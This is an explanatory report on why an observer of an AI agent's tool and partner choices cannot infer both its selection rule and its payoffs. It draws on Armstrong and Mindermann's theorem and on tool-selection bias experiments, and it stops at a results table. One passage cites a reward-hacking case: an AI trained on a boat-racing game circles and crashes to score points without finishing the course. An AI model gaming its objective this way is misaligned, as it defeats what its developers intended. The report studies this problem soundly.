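# Why an AI agent's choices of partners and tools do not reveal both its selection rule and its payoffs

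## What an observer sees when an AI agent picks a partner or a tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions. It may call a tool, such as a weather service or a database search, or hand part of the work to a partner, meaning another agent or model. Often several tools or partners could do the same job, and the agent has to choose one. Software usually logs the choice, so an observer with enough logs can estimate how often the agent chooses each candidate.

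The log does not show what the agent gains from each candidate or how it chooses based on those gains. An observer cannot infer both from the counts alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a decision-maker wants and how it pursues what it wants. The paper is about machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but the theorem is general, so it also applies to an observer watching an AI agent choose tools and partners.

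### One selection step

Suppose a user asks an agent whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, and the agent has access to several thousand tools, far too many to fit in a prompt. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such systems usually work. A search component retrieves a short list of the tools most relevant to the request, and the software puts their names, descriptions and parameters into the model's prompt. The model reasons briefly and names one tool, which the software then calls. When the result comes back, the model either answers the user or selects another tool.

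An *option* is a tool or partner that the agent can pick, and the *menu* is the set of options it has on one occasion. In the Oslo case, the menu might be the five weather services that reached the prompt, each of which is an option. The thousands of tools that the search component left out are not on the menu, however good they are.

AI agents now often choose tools through shared standards. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, every tool has a unique name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The protocol's designers intend tools to be "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the context and the user's request. A human should still be able to refuse a call, but the model normally makes the choice between, for example, two weather services.

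An agent picks a partner in much the same way. A2A is a protocol through which agents find and talk to one another, and each agent that uses it publishes a card. According to A2A's *Agent discovery* guide, the card gives the agent's name, description, provider and skills, and other agents read it to judge whether the agent suits their task. One sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, contains little beyond technical settings, a name and a single skill described as "Say hi."

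*Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model acted as a host agent and chose a partner. The agent received a task, short personality descriptions of six candidates, and a statement that all six were equally capable. It had to pick exactly one and give a one-sentence reason. The researchers recorded the order of the list, the pick and the reason for each of 375 trials. The reason is also an output of the model, so it may or may not describe what actually produced the pick.

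Logs from ordinary use tend to leave out the full menu of tools the agent could have picked. The Model Context Protocol advises client software to log tool usage for audit purposes, which would record the pick but not necessarily the menu. In a sample call that the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog printed for the July 2026 version, the request includes the name of the chosen tool ("search") and its arguments, but not the tools that the model passed over. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard for what such logs should contain, has a field for the tools available to the agent, but it is opt-in. The menu can also be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because a server may change its tool list over time and may show different lists to clients with different permissions. From here on, this report assumes that the observer has a good log, with the task,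 menu and pick for every run, but even a good log does not solve the problem of inferring payoffs.

### Who would want to know, and for what

Operators of tool marketplaces have the most obvious stake in knowing why an agent picks a tool. Many marketplaces charge per request, so whichever tool the agent picks earns the money. Blankenstein and colleagues give a rough minimum for the sums involved. One marketplace, RapidAPI, handles over 9 billion requests a month and recommends a price of at least $0.00003 per request, which comes to at least $270,000 a month for the tools' developers. Nobody seems to know how much of that traffic comes from AI agents. If agents favor one weather service because it serves them best, the operator can leave things alone, but if they favor it because of the wording of its description, the operator may want to change how the marketplace presents its tools.

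The same question comes up with partners. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports simulations of a freight market in which language-model agents choose the carriers. In every experiment, the agents concentrated on a single carrier on the first day. The paper attributes this to preferences that the agents share before the market has any history. That may be right, but it infers the agents' payoffs from their choices, and an operator who acts on it is assuming that those choices don't merely reflect a shared selection rule.

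A developer faces a smaller version of the problem when an agent keeps calling a slow service even though a fast one is listed next to it. The agent may give speed no weight, in which case the developer has to change what it values. Or it may value speed but never consider the second entry on the list, in which case shuffling the list might be enough. Auditors face the problem when they check for fairness and safety. They might ask whether an agent favours partners from its own maker, and Wang and colleagues mention bias audits of agent marketplaces as one use for their work. Blankenstein and colleagues define tool-selection bias as a systematic tendency to favour some tools for reasons unrelated to their true relevance or utility. Under that definition, an auditor cannot establish bias from a lopsided count alone and also needs to know something about the reasons for the agent's choices.

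Last week's counts can be extrapolated to predict next week's picks on the same tasks and menus. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from choices, explain that a summary of behaviour supports some predictions if past conditions varied enough, but that one needs the preferences to predict the effect of a change with no close precedent or to say who would be better off for it. Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data gave little indication of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted and used those estimates to compute the effects of other tax rates. A marketplace that plans to introduce its first usage fee is in a similar position.

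### Patterns, payoffs and rules

Suppose an agent is given one fixed task and picks one of three tools, T1, T2 or T3. Language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can lead to different picks on different runs. Over a very large number of runs, the agent picks T1 in 60 per cent of runs, T2 in 30 per cent and T3 in 10 per cent.

These percentages are one entry in the agent's *selection pattern*, written π, which gives how often the agent picks each option for every task and every menu. Here, π(T1) = 0.6, π(T2) = 0.3 and π(T3) = 0.1. We treat these numbers as exact so that any remaining uncertainty does not come from a small sample. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise give their observer perfect knowledge of the behaviour.

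*Payoffs*, written R, are numbers that measure how much the agent gains from each option in each task, judged by what the agent itself values. A translation tool might have a payoff of 0.9 when the task is to translate a contract and 0 when the task is to check the weather. A fast tool can be good for the user and still have a low payoff if the agent places no value on speed. Payoffs describe what the agent is trying to get, and the numbers need not be stored inside the model. Armstrong and Mindermann call them the reward.

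The *selection rule*, written p, is the function that turns payoffs into a selection pattern. "Always pick the option with the highest payoff" is a selection rule, and so is "pick at random". So is "pick whichever option comes first on the list", which ignores payoffs altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann's word for it is the planner, and they load into it all of the decision-maker's rationality, irrationality and biases. In symbols,

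$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows the right-hand side and wants both things on the left.

A pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a *decomposition* of the pattern. Say an agent chooses between two weather services, A and B, and picks A every time. The rule "always pick the highest payoff", together with payoffs of 1 for A and 0 for B, is a decomposition because it yields A every time. If we swap the two payoffs, the pair is no longer a decomposition, because the rule then yields B.

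The last term, *identified*, comes from econometrics. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. If someone repeatedly reports only the sum of two hidden numbers, the sum is identified but neither number is. For human choices, Rawat and Rust ask whether a unique set of preferences and beliefs would produce the observed behaviour. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge for economists who work with observational data, since such data may not separate the true model from others that predict exactly the same observations. For the agent, the selection pattern is identified by construction. The payoff of T1 is identified only if every decomposition that the observer cannot rule out gives T1 the same payoff.

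### Why choices seem to reveal preferences

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson started the theory of *revealed preference*, which economists use to infer people's preferences from their choices. Observers can't see a shopper's preferences directly, so they watch what the shopper chooses. If the shopper takes an orange when an apple was also available, the choice reveals a preference for the orange.

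To infer a preference from a choice, an observer needs two things besides the choice itself. The observer has to know what else was available, since taking an orange from a shop that stocks only oranges reveals very little, so it is important that a log includes the available options. The observer also has to assume that the shopper takes what they like better. Without that assumption, the observer knows only that the shopper took the orange. Rawat and Rust state the assumption openly. The methods in their survey infer preferences from choices by assuming that people are rational, meaning that their choices maximise the reward they expect. This assumption is shaky even for people. Armstrong and Mindermann point to loss aversion, inconsistency over time, forgetfulness and false beliefs, all of which systematically push choices away from the best option.

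In its plain form, the method also gives contradictory results for T1, T2 and T3. In 60 per cent of runs, the agent picks T1 when T2 is also available, which would reveal that T1 is better. In another 30 per cent, it picks T2 when T1 is also available, which would reveal the opposite. Economists resolve this contradiction by making a further assumption about the selection rule, namely that the chooser is rational and its choices seem random because of influences the observer cannot see.

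Economists have tests for rationality that check whether an agent's choices are consistent, meaning that *some* set of payoffs would make them optimal. An agent that reliably picks the worst option on every menu would pass, because a rational agent with the opposite payoffs would make exactly the same choices.

### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Some of what choices leave uncertain about payoffs is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that T1, T2 and T3 have payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Adding 10 to each gives 15, 13 and 11, and doubling each gives 10, 6 and 2. An agent that always picks the highest payoff would behave identically under all three sets of numbers, so an observer could not tell from its picks which set is right. But in every set T1 is best, T3 is worst, and the step from T3 to T2 is as large as the step from T2 to T1. The sets differ only in their zero point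 and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The observer therefore shouldn't compare one agent's 5 with another agent's 10, but an operator doesn't need that comparison to know which tool serves this agent best.

Ambiguity between the selection rule and the payoffs matters because the same choices can fit opposite payoff rankings. The agent that picks weather service A every time could be choosing the highest payoff, with 1 for A and 0 for B, or the lowest payoff, with 0 for A and 1 for B. The log would be the same in both cases. An operator who wants to keep only the service from which the agent gains more should keep A in the first case and B in the second.

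The second reading, in which the agent seeks out the worst option, seems unlikely, but ordinary rules can also lead an agent to choose the option that benefits it less. Suppose the agent picks the service whose description is closest in wording to the user's request. A could then be chosen every time because its description contains the word "tomorrow", even though the agent would have gained more from B. Blankenstein and colleagues found that this kind of match was the strongest driver of tool choice in the models they tested.

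Watching the agent on more tasks does not necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the ambiguity between selection rule and payoffs from two that researchers already knew about. The first is harmless, because shifting payoffs or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change which option is best. The second arises because a single environment may not bring out all of a chooser's preferences, and it disappears once the observer has seen an optimal chooser in enough different environments. More environments help there because the chooser is known to be optimal, but here the observer doesn't know whether the agent is. An agent that picks the lowest payoff on every task leaves the same log as an agent with the opposite payoffs that always picks the highest.

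## Why any selection pattern fits any payoffs

Reversing the payoffs and the rule together gives a second explanation for the same log, and there are many more. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a one-line proof that, whatever payoffs an observer assumes, some selection rule will turn them into exactly the behaviour in the log. Most of the disagreement is about what an observer could add to the log to narrow down the explanations, and whether a preference for simple ones would be enough.

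### The theorem and its one-line proof

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a decision-maker that moves through a series of *states*. In each state it takes one of a finite number of actions, and the action determines, perhaps with some chance involved, which state comes next. A reward function gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy gives an action for every state, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

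- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To apply this theorem to an agent that picks tools or partners, let a state be a task and its menu, and let an action be a pick from that menu. The policy is then the selection pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann did not discuss tool choice, so this version is derived from their theorem. The first part becomes the claim that for any selection pattern and any payoffs, some selection rule turns those payoffs into that pattern.

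The proof is to choose a rule that ignores its input. Let p be the rule that returns the pattern π whatever payoffs go into it:

$$p(R') = \pi \quad \text{for every } R'.$$

Then p(R) = π holds for any payoffs R, including those the observer wrote down. An agent with a fixed habit makes the same picks whatever its payoffs, so its picks are consistent with any payoffs. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. Offering the agent more menus does not rule out any payoffs, because π already covers every menu.

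In the paper, a policy gives one definite action per state, but a language-model agent may pick T1 on one run and T2 on the next. The proof also works for frequencies, because a rule that ignores payoffs can return a table of frequencies just as it can return a table of single picks. Alternatively, as Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote, their setting can imitate pseudo-random policies. Suppose the software draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the agent picks T1 if u is below 0.6, T2 if u is between 0.6 and 0.9, and T3 otherwise. If the state includes u, the state determines every pick and the original theorem applies unchanged.

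The problem remains even if an observer considers every possible selection rule, not just one that ignores payoffs. Suppose the agent that always picks weather service A over B has three possibilities for its payoffs (A is better, B is better, or they are equal) and two possible patterns (always A, always B). A selection rule assigns one of the two patterns to each of the three possibilities, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Whichever possibility is true, four of the eight rules produce "always A". An observer who starts out thinking all eight rules equally likely therefore learns nothing about the payoffs, however long the log is.

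Armstrong and Mindermann put the same point in terms of probability. The probability of seeing a pattern, given certain payoffs, is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and this has no value until the observer supplies P(p), the probability of each rule before seeing any behaviour. In the example with eight rules, it comes to one half for all three possibilities. They regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

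*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same problem in a model of human–AI interaction. The paper tests whether a classifier can detect an agent's bias from its actions alone, in histories of 25 to 800 steps. Logistic regression, the more flexible gradient-boosted trees and an estimate of the best possible decision rule all scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the payoffs as they arrived did learn something about the bias. The model makes actions uninformative by design, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in practice, but it does show that when actions are uninformative, neither longer histories nor better classifiers help.

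### Three explanations of 60, 30 and 10 per cent

The agent that picks T1, T2 and T3 in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of runs has at least the following three decompositions.

| Payoffs of T1, T2, T3 | Selection rule | Where the agent gains most |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Draw T1, T2 and T3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whatever the payoffs | Nowhere in particular |
| 0.90, 0.21, −0.89 | Probability proportional to exp(payoff) | T1 |
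| −0.90, −0.21, 0.89 | Probability proportional to exp(−payoff) | T3 |

The middle row uses the *softmax rule*, a standard model of noisy rationality. Under this rule, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the *precision* β measures how closely choices follow payoffs. Here β is 1, so the payoffs 0.90, 0.21 and −0.89 have exponentials of about 2.46, 1.23 and 0.41, which add up to 4.10. Dividing each by the total gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

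We can calculate these payoffs from the frequencies by taking the natural logarithm of each and adding 1.41 to all three so that they fit between −1 and 1. The table rounds the payoffs to two decimals, but the unrounded values reproduce the pattern exactly. The bottom row puts a minus sign in front of each payoff and another inside the rule. The two signs cancel, so the probabilities stay the same, but the agent gains most from the tool it picks least.

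The observer could also start from a guess about the payoffs. Suppose a developer is convinced that T2 serves the agent best and assigns payoffs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 to T1, T2 and T3. If the menu always lists the tools in that order, these payoffs also fit the observed choices under a rule that takes the first entry in 60 per cent of runs, the second in 30 per cent and the third in 10 per cent.

Armstrong and Mindermann give general recipes that work for any policy, which they call *degenerate* pairs. For selection, they are:

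- The *indifferent pair* consists of payoffs that are all zero and a rule that returns π regardless.
- The *greedy pair* gives a payoff of 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to everything else, together with a rule that picks the highest payoff. On this reading, the agent wants exactly what it does and never makes a mistake.
- The *anti-greedy pair* reverses the payoffs of the greedy pair and uses a rule that picks the lowest payoff.

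Their Lemma 6 shows that all three pairs produce the policy they start from. For an agent whose picks vary between runs, the greedy pair needs the random number u in the state, so that the payoffs favor T1 when u is below 0.6 and T2 when it is a little higher. The softmax payoffs in the table don't depend on u, but they are no better as evidence of the agent's real payoffs. They are calculated entirely from how often the agent picks each tool, so they would be the same if it had been picking from habit.

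The minus-sign trick is also general. For any rule p, define −p as the rule that first reverses the payoffs and then applies p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Every decomposition (p, R), however sensible, thus has a *negated pair* (−p, −R) that produces the same picks from the opposite payoffs.

### Acting on inferred payoffs

The cost of getting the payoffs wrong depends on what someone does with them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by *regret*, which is how much less a course of action achieves than the best one available, judged by the true payoffs. Write q for the course of action that an operator chooses after studying the agent. The bound that they report is

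$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(q, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{q',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(q', R).$$

The right-hand side contains the largest regret possible for any course of action under any payoffs. Whatever the operator does, its regret is at least half that large under some payoffs, and by Theorem 1 the operator cannot use the log to rule those payoffs out.

The inequality comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a machine whose reward signal may be wrong. If every kind of corruption is possible, each candidate for the true reward has a mirror image that would produce the same signal. The machine's totals under a reward and its mirror image add to a constant, so whatever does well under one does badly under the other. In the paper's example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may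 be an error, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat an unknown planner like an unknown corruption. In what seems a fair assessment, one reviewer of their draft for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS thought this step added little to the 2017 result and said their finding about simplicity was the main contribution.

Suppose again that an operator wants to keep only the weather service that gives the agent the higher payoff, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent always picks A, so the operator infers that A is better and keeps it. If the true payoffs are 0 for A and 1 for B, the operator's regret is 1, the largest possible. With payoffs of 0 and 1, a coin toss has an expected regret of one half whichever service is better, and no other method has a lower worst case. If the operator can keep only one of three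 tools, a random choice has a worst-case expected regret of two thirds. Judged by the worst case alone, acting on the inferred payoffs is riskier than choosing at random.

Few operators should toss the coin, because the bound describes the worst case and does not measure how likely it is. An operator may have good reason to think that agents usually pick services that help them, which would make keeping A sensible. But this is an assumption about the selection rule that the operator did not get from the log.

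The same limit applies to an auditor who only has to name the better service. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which is about language models that represent a particular person, proves this for any two possible worlds that produce identical records but have different preferred actions. A procedure that uses only the records has the same chance of naming each action in both worlds. Its chances of naming the two preferred actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Collecting more records of the same kind does not change this.

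### What a known pattern still predicts

An observer can still use an unchanged agent's past picks to predict its picks on familiar tasks and menus. This doesn't require choosing among the three decompositions in the table, because they all predict the same picks there. Armstrong's post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats working out preferences as a separate task from predicting behaviour. The purpose of working them out is to satisfy them.

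The decompositions give different predictions once payoffs change. Suppose an upgrade raises what the agent gains from T2 by 0.5. With the softmax rule and payoffs of 0.90, 0.21 and −0.89, T2's share of the picks rises from 30 per cent to about 41. It falls to about 21 with the negated pair and stays at 30 with the indifferent pair. An observer could use the upgrade to tell these decompositions apart only by already knowing that the agent gains more from the upgraded tool, which is a fact about payoffs.

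The three agents would differ even more if a developer retrained them to be better at getting what they value. The softmax agent would always pick T1, and the agent in the negated pair would always pick T3. The indifferent agent would have nothing to improve. Anyone who wants to know what the agent is after, and not only what it will do on familiar menus, needs the column of the table where the three rows differ.

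Even an observer who can assume a lot about an agent cannot always predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system picks what it believes is best, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the setting where it has been observed, and that observers can see how well each decision turned out. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all the earlier observations but recommend different treatments for the new patients. The data limit the expected advantage of one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so an observer cannot rule out either. In other cases the limits are tight enough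 to exclude some decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot even assume that the agent picks what it believes is best.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Theorem 1 is one of the *no free lunch* theorems, which show that learning is impossible without some assumption about what one is learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an example in which about 288 quintillion functions fit the same data. At a point the data do not cover, equal numbers of these functions give each of the 19 possible values, so the data provide no reason to prefer any of them. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simple explanations. For example, any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but the simplest rule gives 10.

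Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out the strange decompositions. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A decomposition is simple if a short program can output both the rule and the payoffs.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. Occam's razor would then select the sensible decomposition, but only because the designer had built in the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to *reasonable* languages, in which turning a decomposition into its indifferent, greedy, anti-greedy or negated version never lengthens the shortest program by more than a small constant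 c. These operations are all easy to program. Picking the highest payoff, for instance, takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

Proposition 7 states that in a reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest decompositions of any policy. The proof for the indifferent pair goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest decomposition (p, R) there is, whatever it looks like.
2. Apply p to R, which gives the pattern π.
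3. Build the rule that always returns π, and set all payoffs to zero.

These steps produce the indifferent pair and add at most c to the length of the program, so the sensible decomposition can be at most c shorter than the indifferent pair. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. For the agent that picks T1, T2 and T3, the indifferent pair stores three frequencies in the rule and the softmax pair stores three payoffs and a formula, so neither is much shorter than the other.

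Proposition 8 covers the negated pair (−p, −R). It differs from (p, R) only by two minus signs, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. Even an observer who ruled out every degenerate pair could not use simplicity to tell whether the agent gains most from T1 or from T3.

How much this proves depends on the size of c. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program, so a gap of only ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann require c to be intuitively low but do not calculate a limit for it. The NeurIPS reviewer had complained that the results would mean little if a similar constant in the draft were large. This is a real weakness on paper, but a gap that comes from how a language writes minus signs is a poor reason to believe anything about an agent. The gap also doesn't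 grow as the log gets longer, because the constant does not depend on the decomposition, as Armstrong notes in a LessWrong post. In ordinary learning, more data would eventually outweigh a bad choice of language.

Some other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would count against the greedy pair, which works out the agent's pick again for every option it compares. But the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the pattern itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the penalty for the greedy pair by letting the rule read the program that computes the payoffs. Limiting the complexity of only the rule or only the payoffs does not help either, because the greedy pair has a very simple rule and the indifferent pair has very simple payoffs. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would still allow mixtures, such as using the indifferent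 pair for weather tasks and the greedy pair for translation tasks.

### Is the sensible decomposition complex?

Propositions 7 and 8 show only that Occam's razor cannot favour the right decomposition by much. Armstrong and Mindermann go further in Conjecture 9. They conjecture that for people, the sensible decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is well above the minimum complexity. Nobody has formally defined "sensible" in this sense, so their three-part case is mostly qualitative.

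They first point out how detailed human biases are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible decomposition has to include the exact size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They then argue that much of this detail is not in the behaviour, because people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are rational. Their last point is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and have not found one.

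Critics of the paper point out that this argument shows the sensible decomposition is complex, but not that it is more complex than the simplest way of producing the behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too. If people act by applying a planning process to a set of desires, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain those two parts. The indifferent pair would then have to contain that whole program plus a wrapper, making it slightly longer than the sensible pair. The critics add that the argument proves too much, because it would also make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and one could build degenerate versions of those as well, such as a law that lists everything that happens.

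Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a sensible decomposition must not only produce the behaviour but also imply how far each choice falls short of the best one, which amounts to a full account of the person's biases. The degenerate pairs imply almost no such information, because every choice is perfect under the indifferent and greedy pairs and equally bad under the anti-greedy pair. The account of biases makes the sensible pair longer unless it can be derived simply from the behaviour. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because a physicist can set up new initial conditions and see whether the law still holds, but an observer who only watches an agent cannot set its payoffs.

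The critics seem right that nobody has established Conjecture 9, and the paper labels it a conjecture. But even if it is false, the practical gain is small. The sensible decomposition would then be the simplest, but its negated pair would be at most c more complex.

### Agents with documented code or training

The case for Conjecture 9 rests on human biases, so it may not apply to software. Suppose a developer writes a selector that gives each tool a score of 0.7 × quality − 0.3 × price and calls the tool with the highest score. The obvious decomposition treats the score as the payoff and "pick the highest" as the rule. This decomposition is short, and probably close to the shortest program that produces these picks, so Conjecture 9 looks false for this agent.

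An observer with only the log would gain little, because a selector that picks the lowest value of 0.3 × price − 0.7 × quality makes the same picks and is about as short. The documentation separates the two. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example in an appendix. Alice, a poker player, calls a bet. She may want to win money, or she may read the strength of her opponent's hand differently and want to lose to flatter him. The call fits both explanations, but her algorithm could distinguish them if, for example, it estimated the chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was high. They add that the variable names in the algorithm must mean what they appear to mean. A variable called "quality" in the selector might actually hold the number of adverts a vendor has bought.

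Even complete and accurate code sometimes does not determine an agent's payoffs. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier version of Armstrong's LessWrong post, describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. That is its entire algorithm. The agent may value the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, or the second, in which case the switch frees it to act on them. Or the switch may change what it values. One commenter objected that such an agent has no payoffs, any more than a retractable pen does, and that the idea applies only to systems that predict the consequences of their actions and choose the best, such as chess programs. The objection is reasonable for the button-presser, but Armstrong had already raised a doubt about chess programs. A program that goes out of its way to keep its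 bishops may want to keep them, or it may want to win and have a bug that overrates bishops.

Suppose one line of an agent's selection code subtracts 0.2 from the score of every tool from a new vendor. One developer may say that the agent dislikes new vendors. Another may say that it doesn't, and that the line is a crude safeguard that distorts its choices. Both can read the code and predict the same picks, but they would disagree about whether removing the line helps the agent get what it values.

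Most of the agents in this report choose with a language model, and the documentation for these models covers only the last step of the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to state its choice in a single token (a word or piece of a word), it selects that token by exactly the softmax formula. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token, and the formula turns these scores into probabilities. The paper treats the logits as utilities, or payoffs, and uses them to estimate the models' attitudes to risk.

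The formula specifies how logits become choices, but not whether the logits measure the model's payoffs. In the paper's own results, the models' choices respond to economically irrelevant features of the menu. If an option's label raises its logit, either the label is part of the model's payoffs or the logit contains something besides payoffs. Knowing the formula therefore does not separate the selection rule from the payoffs.

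Even a documented training objective may not reveal an agent's payoffs or its selection rule. A developer may publish that training rewarded an agent for completing tasks and penalised it for cost. This explains what shaped the agent's choices, but the trained agent might value something that usually accompanied the reward, or it might have acquired a habit of calling certain tools. An objective can also differ from what the developer intended. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system that was trained on a boat-racing game and never finished the course, because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles.

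Some researchers have tried to infer the implicit rewards of language models trained on human feedback from how the models behave. *Learning from Failures* (2025) names non-identifiability as a central limitation of these methods, because infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The paper proposes treating the models' failures as extra constraints and reports that this narrows the range of reward functions that fit.

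### Is the class of selection rules too wide?

Theorem 1 counts any function from payoffs to patterns as a selection rule, including one that makes the agent seek the worst outcome on certain days and one that lists all the agent's future picks. A fair objection is that no real agent works like this, so we can learn little about real agents from a theorem that needs such rules.

Commenters on Armstrong's post made this objection in several forms. One gave the example of a person who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich. The person could have used the knife on themselves, and the commenter argued that since they didn't, we can surely rule out payoffs under which they wanted to. The commenter added that there are plenty of similarly natural assumptions and that a handful might be enough. Another commenter suggested requiring that the payoffs be simple and that the agent be much better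 than chance at achieving them.

Armstrong agreed that such assumptions rule out the particular examples in the post. But there are a great many other decompositions, many of them simpler than the sensible one. Each assumption removes only some of them, so an observer who adds enough to single out the sensible payoffs has more or less written those payoffs by hand. Armstrong also doubted that anyone had stated the "natural" assumptions precisely enough for a machine to use, and expected this to look harder once someone tried. In the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the rule or the payoffs that the inference requires and that nobody can learn from the behaviour itself. They see people's routine agreement about what other people want as a sign that people share many such assumptions.

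The objection is weaker for AI agents than for people because some of the odd rules are realistic. Given what Blankenstein and colleagues found about tool descriptions, an agent that picks tools could plausibly follow a rule that matches wording and ignores payoffs. The rule that deliberately seeks the lowest payoff is much less plausible, and an observer loses very little by excluding it. But the observer still excludes it using background knowledge about how people build agents.

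Narrowing the class of possible rules helps, but how much depends on which rules remain. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that learn from experience until, on average, they do about as well as the best policy. An observer of such an agent can learn the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. If the agent with three tools settles on T1, the observer can conclude that T1 is best but not whether T2 is better than T3. The paper also shows how an observer who can assume the softmax rule can estimate all the payoffs, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

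Economists take a similar approach, and Rawat and Rust explain it by counting unknowns. The frequencies for T1, T2 and T3 must add up to 1, so only two of them can vary independently. If the observer fixes one of the three payoffs as a reference point, only two payoffs are unknown. With the rule fixed as well, the two frequencies can determine the two payoffs. When the rule is also unknown, there are more unknowns than independent frequencies, so the frequencies can't determine both the rule and the payoffs.

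Restrictions that sound strong can still be too weak, however. After their no-free-lunch theorem, Everitt and colleagues consider a much milder setting, in which the reward signal is wrong in at most a few states and high rewards are common. They construct cases with at most two such states in which a machine that treats the signal as correct ends up with nearly the worst possible regret. So does a machine that uses probability to account for possible errors in the signal, because it cannot determine from its observations where the signal is wrong.

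## What experiments on AI agents' choices show, and the rival explanations that fit

Experimenters can reorder a menu, rewrite a tool's description or hide a partner's name to see which changes alter an agent's choices. Such experiments have ruled out some simple accounts of how language-model agents choose. But their results still fit more than one combination of selection rule and payoffs, and the payoffs in those combinations are quite different.

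### Interchangeable tools in a rotated list

In October 2025, Blankenstein and colleagues published the first version of their study of tool-selection bias. They took ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, and all the tools in a group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language. GPT-4 flagged tools that didn't belong, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five tools could answer.

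Language models tend to favour tools near the top of a list, so a tool that always came first would look popular for that reason alone. The researchers therefore ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool appeared once in each position (A, B, C, D, E, then B, C, D, E, A, and so on). Rotation keeps most neighbours together, with A right before B in four of the five lists, but this seems to matter little. When the researchers shuffled the lists at random for GPT-3.5, no tool's share of selections changed by more than about ten percentage points.

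Each model got two scores. The provider score is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of picks that went to tool i. It equals the fraction of picks that would have to move to other tools to make the shares even. The position score is the same calculation with list positions in place of tools. An agent that always picks the same tool scores 0.8 for provider and 0 for position, and an agent that always picks the top entry scores 0 and 0.8.

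| Model | Provider score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.277 | 0.391 |
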